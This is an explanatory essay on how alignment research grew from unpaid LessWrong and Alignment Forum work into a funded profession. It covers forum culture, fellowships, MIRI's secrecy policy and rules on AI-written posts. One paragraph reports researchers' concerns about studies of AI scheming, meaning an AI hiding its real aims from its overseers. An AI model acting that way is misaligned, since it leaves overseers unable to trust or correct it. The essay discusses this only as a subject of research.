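In 2019 Wei Dai attended a retreat with many alignment researchers and found that the vast majority posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. He asked why in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*. One of the fullest answers came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who also wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research. Shah thought most of the forum's readers held a set of assumptions he didn't share, which he first called "the MIRI viewpoint" and then renamed "viewpoint X" because the first name wasn't quite accurate.

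Shah described people with viewpoint X as focused on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions. He said they want every idea to connect by logical steps to a full solution, value precision over designs that can tolerate errors, and assume, like security engineers, that anything that can go wrong will. He objected mainly to the demand for precision and the emphasis on explicit utility functions, and found the rest reasonable in moderation.

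When Dai asked for examples, Shah pointed to his own three-chapter series of posts on value learning. The third chapter set out what he actually believed, and he had written the first two largely to help people with viewpoint X see why anyone might think that way. Posts in the third chapter got fewer votes than most posts in the other two. So did the first chapter's posts on misspecification, the problem that a system's model of human behaviour may be wrong. Shah also looked at about the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum. Leaving aside newsletters and a retrospective, he classified all of them as viewpoint X, and he could hardly remember a comment from any other position.

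Readers tend to stop partway through a long series, so a third chapter would probably get fewer votes anyway. That doesn't explain the low votes for posts in the first chapter, which makes those posts Shah's better example. His count of recent posts is weaker evidence, because he himself judged which ones fitted a viewpoint that he admitted he hadn't defined precisely.

The voting system could reinforce a forum's existing tastes. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users with higher standing, and moderators check every newcomer's first contribution. Users gain standing from other people's votes, so those whose writing has pleased existing readers get more say over what does well next. One regular contributor admitted that he hadn't been much invested in his research topic when he took it up and had mostly wanted attention on LessWrong. Someone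 with that motive would quickly notice which subjects attracted votes.

Dai replied that many MIRI researchers had moved away from insisting on a complete chain of reasoning, though he found it "scary" that almost nobody knew how their current work led to a full solution. Shah agreed that they had changed, but thought the change had mostly led them to study the nature of intelligence instead of proposing partial solutions. He didn't think recruiting people with other views would obviously help. Some machine learning researchers already understood viewpoint X and avoided discussing it because they didn't expect to get anywhere.

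Shah kept posting even though the forum's preferences discouraged him. He is among the five most prolific writers on value alignment in Kirchner and colleagues' figures, which run to 2022. But he had colleagues nearby who shared his views, and a hobbyist with the same views but no such colleagues might have stopped.

### Who stayed away

Most of the other reasons in Dai's thread were unrelated to viewpoints. One researcher found conversation more valuable per minute than commenting, and worried that hasty comments would contain mistakes and reflect badly on him. Others said they preferred talking to friends, or that readers expected polished writing. Shah had once switched from public comments to private messages with Turner, and estimated that they reached an understanding about five times faster. He thought the messages would be nearly useless to newcomers, so he posted a summary.

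One researcher stayed away from LessWrong because he didn't want his sense of good research to drift towards the average taste there. He thought the field would gain more from people who worked out their own view of alignment than from people guided by what was popular on the site. He had also read through the list of Alignment Forum members and thought it represented one particular viewpoint much better than it represented the field.

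One person who described himself as "basically thinking alone" wanted more comments, but wasn't surprised that people with access to research retreats posted so little. The forum therefore tended to lose people who had other places to talk, so the field may have been broader than the forum. But the forum was most of what a hobbyist with no other alignment researchers in town could see of the field.

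### A shared culture

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, according to a summary by the university's centre for information technology policy (CITP). The researchers examined four activities that sustain this community: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

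Ahmed described the work in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 by looking at the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to see who did AI safety work. Many of the people it found had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some had studied philosophy. They had often read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The careers site 80,000 Hours described AI safety as important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs in it. People on the forums built quickly on one another's unreviewed research because they thought the problem was urgent, and some worked without pay.

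A newcomer could meet the same assumptions at every stage and mistake the repetition for agreement among independent sources. They might read about the danger from AI in a forum post, take a probability of disaster from a forecast, and then write an essay for a prize whose judges had read the same post.

Ahmed and her colleagues described one community and didn't examine others in depth, so they can't show that it was more closed than an ordinary university department. They also studied it at its richest. An SL4 subscriber in 2003 had no careers site or prize contest, and far fewer forecasts to read. If opinion on that list was narrow, the simpler cause was that few people had heard of the subject and one person had founded both the list and the institute its members volunteered for.

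Ahmed criticises the field and regards much of the fear of powerful AI as speculative, but her findings about how people join don't depend on this view. She was fairly generous about their motives. Most of her interviewees were very earnest, and not all of them identified with effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible that paid for much of the field. Many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma, as hobbyists had when a professional risked looking like a crackpot for mentioning superintelligence.

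### Programmes of one or two people

A community that protects odd ideas can also help people develop them. *aog's Shortform* argues that close-knit intellectual "scenes" make new ideas more likely, because members share a framework in which ideas that sound strange to outsiders make sense. The history of updateless decision theory supports this, since Dai's ideas progressed much further on LessWrong than they had on his everything-list. But LessWrong's readers wouldn't have helped much with an idea about neural networks.

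Some people pursued quite different ideas. Bill Hibbard spent years defending reinforcement learning on a mailing list whose founder thought it was the wrong tool. More recently, Steven Byrnes, a physicist, started writing about alignment in his spare time and later made it his job. He studies how people might control an AI that works like a human brain.

Byrnes argues that large parts of the brain, including the cortex, learn almost everything from experience. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has built-in drives and supplies the rewards that steer the learning. Engineers might copy the learning part without understanding the built-in part. They would then have a very capable AI with whatever drives they had happened to give it. Byrnes wants to find out how the built-in part produces compassion and other social instincts, in the hope of giving an AI something similar.

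Byrnes is looking to neuroscience for the explanation missing from Hibbard's analogy of the baby and its mother. Kirchner and colleagues counted 32 articles by Byrnes in the value alignment group, more than by anyone except Armstrong.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote 57 of the articles on foundations. He looks for "selection theorems", results about what kinds of agent a training process or an environment will tend to produce. He also thinks that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because the world makes those concepts useful. If so, people might be able to point an AI at a particular thing in the world and be confident that it had understood which thing they meant. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, lists about two full-time people on the programme since August 2019.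 It lists four to six people on Team Shard, which studied how training gives a system its values.

A conventional department might not have supported any of these programmes at the start, and their assumptions about future AI differ a good deal. This is the best evidence that unpaid and independent work widened the range of ideas, though it widened the range of methods much less. Byrnes drew on published neuroscience and Wentworth on mathematics, and both could do most of their work with a computer and a library.

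Having many small programmes also made it hard to keep track of them. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 index, describes the field as having "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers had no common knowledge of who was working on what, which projects people had abandoned and why, or which had merely changed their names. The field had no departments or journals to keep such records, so a newcomer could easily spend a year on an idea that somebody had already tried and dropped.

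### The argument over academia

Ford's article is a recent version of the charge that the field is too narrow. She argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by building their own system of training, funding and publishing, but lost outside scrutiny. Her publication, Transformer, is part of that system, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

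The distance was partly the academics' choice. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger has also blamed LessWrong, where some confident, unsupported claims convinced established researchers that its users didn't realise how little they knew.

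In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to. Vladimir Slepnev would have recognised the second reason. The first is more worrying, because these researchers are unlikely to hear an objection that neither they nor their colleagues have thought of.

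Speed is a better reason to skip academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. But skipping these venues can waste time. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep reinventing existing methods. Slepnev had a similar experience with cooperating programs.

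Ford also quotes researchers who worry about "groupthink" in studies of scheming (an AI hiding its real aims from its overseers). They compare these studies to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the animals did. They take the danger of scheming seriously, and their warning is about the methods used to study it.

Transformer's readers disagreed about how much of this still applied. One thought most of the critique was a few years out of date. This reader argued that training programmes recruited mainly rationalists and effective altruists before ChatGPT because most of the interested people belonged to those groups, but that the programmes now advertised much more widely. The reader also called the variety of approaches "truly astounding" and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Ford says AI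 safety is especially walled off, but she gives no figures comparing it with other fields. Another reader, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with Ford that people put too much effort into quick progress on research that fits the existing paradigm, and too little into checking their assumptions.

A third reader pointed out that most participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference. The reader said that those who don't are doing research that academics don't find interesting. If that is right, the research furthest from academic interests gets the least outside checking.

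## How unpaid work gave way to a profession

Alignment research gradually became a paid occupation. Donors began making large grants to organisations around 2015, AI companies hired their own safety researchers, and money for individuals and training followed. MATS now pays newcomers $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals, for the kind of research that LessWrong users once did after work.

### Grants and company jobs

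After Musk's $10 million in 2015, much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, eight times what it gave MIRI that year. OpenAI's safety work had picked up pace in 2016, the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. People who could train neural networks now had a better chance of a salary than those who could prove theorems about ideal agents.

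Funding for individuals came a little later. In 2018 Open Philanthropy introduced annual fellowships, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, started making grants more regularly. By 2020 the Fund was increasingly funding individuals. It supported Robert Kralisch, for example, as an independent alignment researcher. People could now ask for a few months' living costs without joining MIRI or a university.

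Grant income was less secure than an engineer's salary. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $15–20 million in 2021, largely because the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen in price. The FTX Future Fund launched in 2022 and collapsed that November along with the exchange that financed it. The collapse could end a project for a researcher who lived on grants, though a hobbyist with a day job might not have been affected.

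### How many people do it now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same writer's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. In 2014, Bostrom guessed that about six people were working on how to control a superintelligent machine.

The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they are about 15% of the field, which seems low for companies of this size. The writer looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He counted only teams that worked on safety full time, which leaves out people who move between safety and other work. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

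Another reader noticed that the writer kept revising his figures for past years upwards. If he had been overlooking people until they had worked in the field for several years, he was probably undercounting the present by 50–100%, which would put the technical total between 900 and 1,200. But part of the revision came from a new method that applies an organisation's current staff count to all its earlier years, which overstates the early figures. The writer agreed that his figure of about 50 for 2015 was too high after someone who had been around at the time remembered at most 30.

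The best available figure for 2025 is 1,100, which is more likely too low than too high. If technical staff kept growing at the 21% a year the writer found, their number would have passed 700 during 2026. The count includes almost no hobbyists because it is a list of organisations. The only individuals on it are Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, each counted as one full-time job.

### Camps and fellowships

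| Programme | Latest known intake | Pay | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, three months online | 405 applications for 32 projects (2025) | $1,000–1,500 in total, if funds allow | 43 jobs and 10 organisations over all editions |
| MATS, 10 to 12 weeks | About 2,200 applicants, 120 offers (summer 2026) | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | About 80% of alumni in AI safety or security |

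AI Safety Camp is closest to the older, unpaid way of working. Its organisers choose project leaders, who assemble small teams of newcomers from anywhere in the world. For the 2025 edition, they planned to pay project leaders first, then team members in low-income countries, but didn't have the $78,000 required to offer stipends to everyone else who needed one.

AI Safety Camp's organisers have sometimes been close to volunteers themselves. They began the ninth edition without funds and warned that they had no savings left to do it again. That edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. For the twelfth, they asked for $126,000 to cover organisers' salaries and project costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The budget doesn't mention stipends.

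Forty-three jobs is a modest number for a programme that has had as many as 130 participants at once, though the organisers list only the positions they know about. They also report that projects begun at the camp later received $1.4 million in grants. Two projects received almost two thirds of this, and one of the organisers, Remmelt Ellen, leads one of them. The camp commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, but it isn't fully independent because both of Arb's founders are alumni of the camp. A reader was impressed by how many participants had found jobs at relevant organisations, and roughly calculated that the camp produced about 75 quality-adjusted years of research per million dollars, or half that if newcomers took three years to start work.

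The camp's supporters mostly argue that it is cheap and accepts people with little experience. Tristan Williams, who led a project, thought another programme would have rejected him for lack of experience, whereas the camp judged him largely on his idea. Another former project leader wanted the organisers to be stricter, because beginners can't easily tell which research directions are worthwhile. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, replied that they already required every project to explain plausibly how it would help.

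Anna Salamon's call for visiting fellows in December 2009 soon brought in 19 emails. MATS is much more selective. For its summer 2026 programme, it used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest (MATS, 2026). The 600 or so with the highest scores could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

The scoring formula for the experimental track shows how far the skills in demand have changed:

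Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics directly contributes only 7% of the total score, against 17.5% for machine learning engineering. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is distant from the projects they want, which can remove a fifth of the total. Many of the people at MIRI's workshops would have done badly on this track, but MATS has a separate track for theory and also welcomes researchers who have no machine learning experience but can show strong reasoning.

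Since late 2021, MATS has supported more than 500 researchers, and it reports that around 10% of alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or research team. Over 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. These results are better than the camp's, but MATS accepts only about one applicant in eighteen, so many of its fellows would probably have succeeded anyway. In a survey of 123 alumni, 32 said MATS had improved their skills, but nearly as many (30) said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said they had got a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that satisfied and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

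Training has also grown faster than employment. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships that year, about twice the number who had full-time jobs in the field in 2025. Organisations were short of senior researchers to supervise them. Many fellows will presumably return to other careers, and some will do alignment research in their spare time, as people did before the fellowships existed.

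### The same institute, 2009 and 2026

MIRI still invites people for short stays, but the terms have changed. In 2009, when it was called the Singularity Institute, it gave visiting fellows board and lodging, and by 2011 some also received $1,500 a month. For 2026, MIRI offered fellows on its Technical Governance Team $1,200 a week for eight 40-hour weeks, or $30 an hour (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*). These fellows earn more in nine days than some earlier fellows received in cash for a month, though prices have risen and the earlier fellows paid no rent. MIRI now provides housing only for an opening week in Berkeley, after which most fellows work from home.

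The higher pay is also for different work. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research towards policy and outreach (MIRI 2024). The fellows might study whether inspectors could detect AI training from the behaviour of monitored chips, or which legal powers an American president could use to halt AI development. Brewer and Barnett looked for people with research or policy experience who could work alone for long stretches, while Salamon had required neither.

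MIRI still hopes to find full-time staff among the fellows. But someone without savings can now afford to find out whether they are good at the work, provided they can take eight weeks off and don't need a visa, which MIRI can't sponsor.

### Where the early contributors went

Several of MIRI's former research associates went on to careers in the field. Paul Christiano went to OpenAI and left around the beginning of 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center. Daniel Dewey worked at Open Philanthropy, where he advised on grants to people doing the kind of work he had once done unpaid. Soares and Benya Fallenstein joined MIRI's staff, and Fallenstein's ideas led to part of the research that MIRI was keeping private in 2018. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, as having the equivalent of two full-time researchers.

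Others stayed outside the profession. Wei Dai remained independent, Bill Hibbard had already retired, and Vladimir Slepnev seems never to have made alignment his job. Who joined depended more on who wanted a career in alignment, and was free to start one when the jobs appeared, than on how important their ideas were. MIRI's salaried researchers built on both Dai's and Slepnev's ideas.

### The argument over openness

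Unpaid contributors depended on published work because they had no colleagues to keep them informed. In 2012, Dai questioned whether the Singularity Institute should encourage public research on Friendly AI. He thought nobody could reliably tell in advance which problems were safe to discuss, and that research was hard to stop once it was well under way. He had begun to worry about decision theory, but was "having trouble getting even myself to stop".

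He also thought that safe problems led to dangerous ones. Someone might start by asking what humanity would want if it knew more, which seems harmless. To answer that, they would have to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to reasoning under logical uncertainty. Those last two subjects might be useful to a person trying to build an unfriendly AI. Even if the first researchers were discreet, their publications would attract others who cared more about their academic reputations.

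Muehlhauser said he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, but open work had benefits as well as drawbacks. This puzzled Dai further, because Yudkowsky wanted a small, secretive team to build Friendly AI, yet the Institute was supporting associates who published freely and had put out a list of open problems.

Vladimir Nesov made the best case for openness. He guessed that humanity had a 97% chance of never solving Friendly AI if nobody worked on it before whole brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer), and a 95% chance if people did. By his estimate, open research might raise the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5% even if it made a disaster more likely within any given period. He doubted that a closed project would get started without an existing body of theory and gifted young mathematicians who already cared about the problem, so he wanted research to begin in the open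 and become closed later.

Dai replied that this assumed there would be a later stage, in which people tried to build Friendly AI directly. He preferred to aim for brain emulation or more intelligent humans first. He thought that if the Institute intended to go private, it would have to stop encouraging open research well before then, because an open community wouldn't disband when asked. Nesov's percentages were guesses and can't settle the matter, but Dai was right about the community, since people on LessWrong were still reworking his decision theory twelve years later.

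In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its work private. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. MIRI was still working on agent foundations, but had also started writing software to test its ideas. It was looking for an approach that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method by which modern AI systems learn through many small corrections.

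Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger of publishing. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This keeps track of errors without making any calculation faster. Soares thought MIRI should share any discoveries like that as widely as possible. A discovery like probability theory could be dangerous to publish. Probability theory can't by itself pick out the cats in a set of photographs, but it was central to the invention of the machine learning that can. Soares didn't know which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and thought it could take years to find out.

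Soares admitted that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory. That is some evidence, at least so far, against Dai's fear in 2012 that decision theory would help the wrong people. But Soares's other reasons for secrecy didn't depend on the research being dangerous. Writing for outsiders took time, and many MIRI researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case an idea turned out to be unsafe to share. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These reports were impressions from people who already found the secrecy appealing.

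The drawbacks fell heavily on outsiders. Soares expected MIRI to get less feedback from visitors and remote scholars, to have fewer chances to try out collaborators and to be less useful to researchers elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to judge its work. MIRI would try to make up for the damage to recruitment, but he thought it would probably suffer most of the other drawbacks in full. He invited outsiders who shared MIRI's interests to get in touch and perhaps join the team.

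That was little help to people who wanted to contribute without changing jobs. Updateless decision theory had improved because strangers could read a post and find its mistakes. Outsiders couldn't do that with research they weren't allowed to see, and beginners could no longer follow MIRI's latest results to learn what it considered promising. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where the most popular comment was about the value of focus, so at least some readers took the argument seriously.

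It is hard to judge whether the policy worked. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. The field-growth analysis lists MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024. The problems may have been too difficult even with outside help, but because of the secrecy, few people can learn from the attempt.

### Fewer answers from professionals

Researchers elsewhere kept publishing, but they didn't necessarily talk to amateurs. When a group of strategy researchers encouraged others to share their thinking in blog posts, Dai said he had been doing quite a lot of that and had heard little from people who worked on strategy professionally. He couldn't tell whether they didn't read the forums or felt uncomfortable discussing strategy in public.

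The reply was that it was probably a bit of both, and mostly incentives and habit. Researchers at FHI and OpenAI were under no pressure to post on LessWrong, didn't regard its users as their main peer group, and already had colleagues who could give them quick feedback. This is normal for professionals, but it left Dai writing for people less likely to know whether he was right. If professionals seldom answered someone who had invented one of the field's best-known theories, a newcomer had little reason to expect a response.

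### What unpaid contributors do now

Much of the organised unpaid work in 2025 and 2026 took place at AI Safety Camp. The camp reports that projects from its tenth edition led to published papers and funded research, and helped participants move into full-time work (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026 and included a project to make short YouTube videos about AI (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The camp covers a much wider range of work than the early mailing lists did, including campaigns to slow AI development.

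Some of this work has reached professionals. The AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, and one of its members, Ariel Gil, said in January 2025 that European AI standards then nearing completion would have been much weaker without it. Marcel Mir joined a camp team as a recent law graduate. The team designed a way for AI developers to disclose which copyrighted material they had trained on, and submitted it to a European Union consultation. Mir was still in contact with people drafting the EU's code of practice for AI companies, and was about to start a job at a policy organisation in Brussels. Both men were supporting the camp's fundraising appeal, so they had reason to emphasise its successes. Still, writing consultation submissions is a good task for volunteers, because it needs no laboratory and the submissions are judged on their merits.

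Earlier camp teams also wrote technical papers, including one on goal misgeneralisation, the wrong-goal problem for which the AI Alignment Awards later offered prizes. But this kind of research increasingly takes more computing than an amateur can afford. MATS gives each technical fellow up to $16,000 a month for computing, while a whole camp team could expect at most $1,000.

AI assistants reduce some of the other disadvantages of working alone. A hobbyist can ask a language model to find earlier research, check an argument or correct the English of a draft. One LessWrong user estimated that the model Claude now did 40–50% of their thinking. As an example, they pointed to two of their comments in the same discussion, one written with Claude's help that had 13 votes and one written without it that had 1. Two comments are very weak evidence, and readers vote for good prose as well as good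 ideas. But this user described their own thinking as hard for others to follow, and Claude helped them make it understandable.

The same assistants let people produce weak posts in minutes. One LessWrong moderator said the site was getting about a dozen obviously AI-written submissions a day. The team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, because checking them for sound ideas would have taken hours. A critic objected that good research should be enough, and that a researcher shouldn't also have to persuade people to read it because a machine had helped. The policy will sometimes reject a good idea, but experienced readers were already scarce, and reading every such post carefully would have left them less time for people who had done more of the work themselves.

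In 2025, LessWrong banned AI-written text from first posts. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for everything and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. An AI program acting on its own normally needed a human collaborator, but could post without one if it had information that wasn't widely known and there was good reason to believe that publishing it would make a good future substantially more likely. In March 2026, LessWrong changed its policy again to require that AI-written passages appear in labelled sections.

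The EA Forum (2026), where effective altruists also discuss alignment, at first relied on writers to disclose their use of AI. Some who had used it only for research added needless disclaimers, while others claimed to have thoroughly edited posts they had barely touched. Since July 2026 the forum has run each post through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, and labelled those it flags as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. One reader objected that the label would miss someone who restated an AI's faulty reasoning in their own words, and would count against someone who had checked every step but let the AI write it up. The objection is correct, and in research the reasoning matters more than who wrote the text. Another reader wanted the label anyway, because he came to the forum to talk to people.

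The head of the EA Forum's online team was reluctant to treat all writing done with AI as bad, and in *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* described a case in which a model had mostly helped someone turn their own ideas into a post they might never have written otherwise. A LessWrong user, by contrast, asked a model how an alignment researcher who works on present-day systems would respond to their draft, revised it accordingly, and reported that the post was much better but still unpublished.
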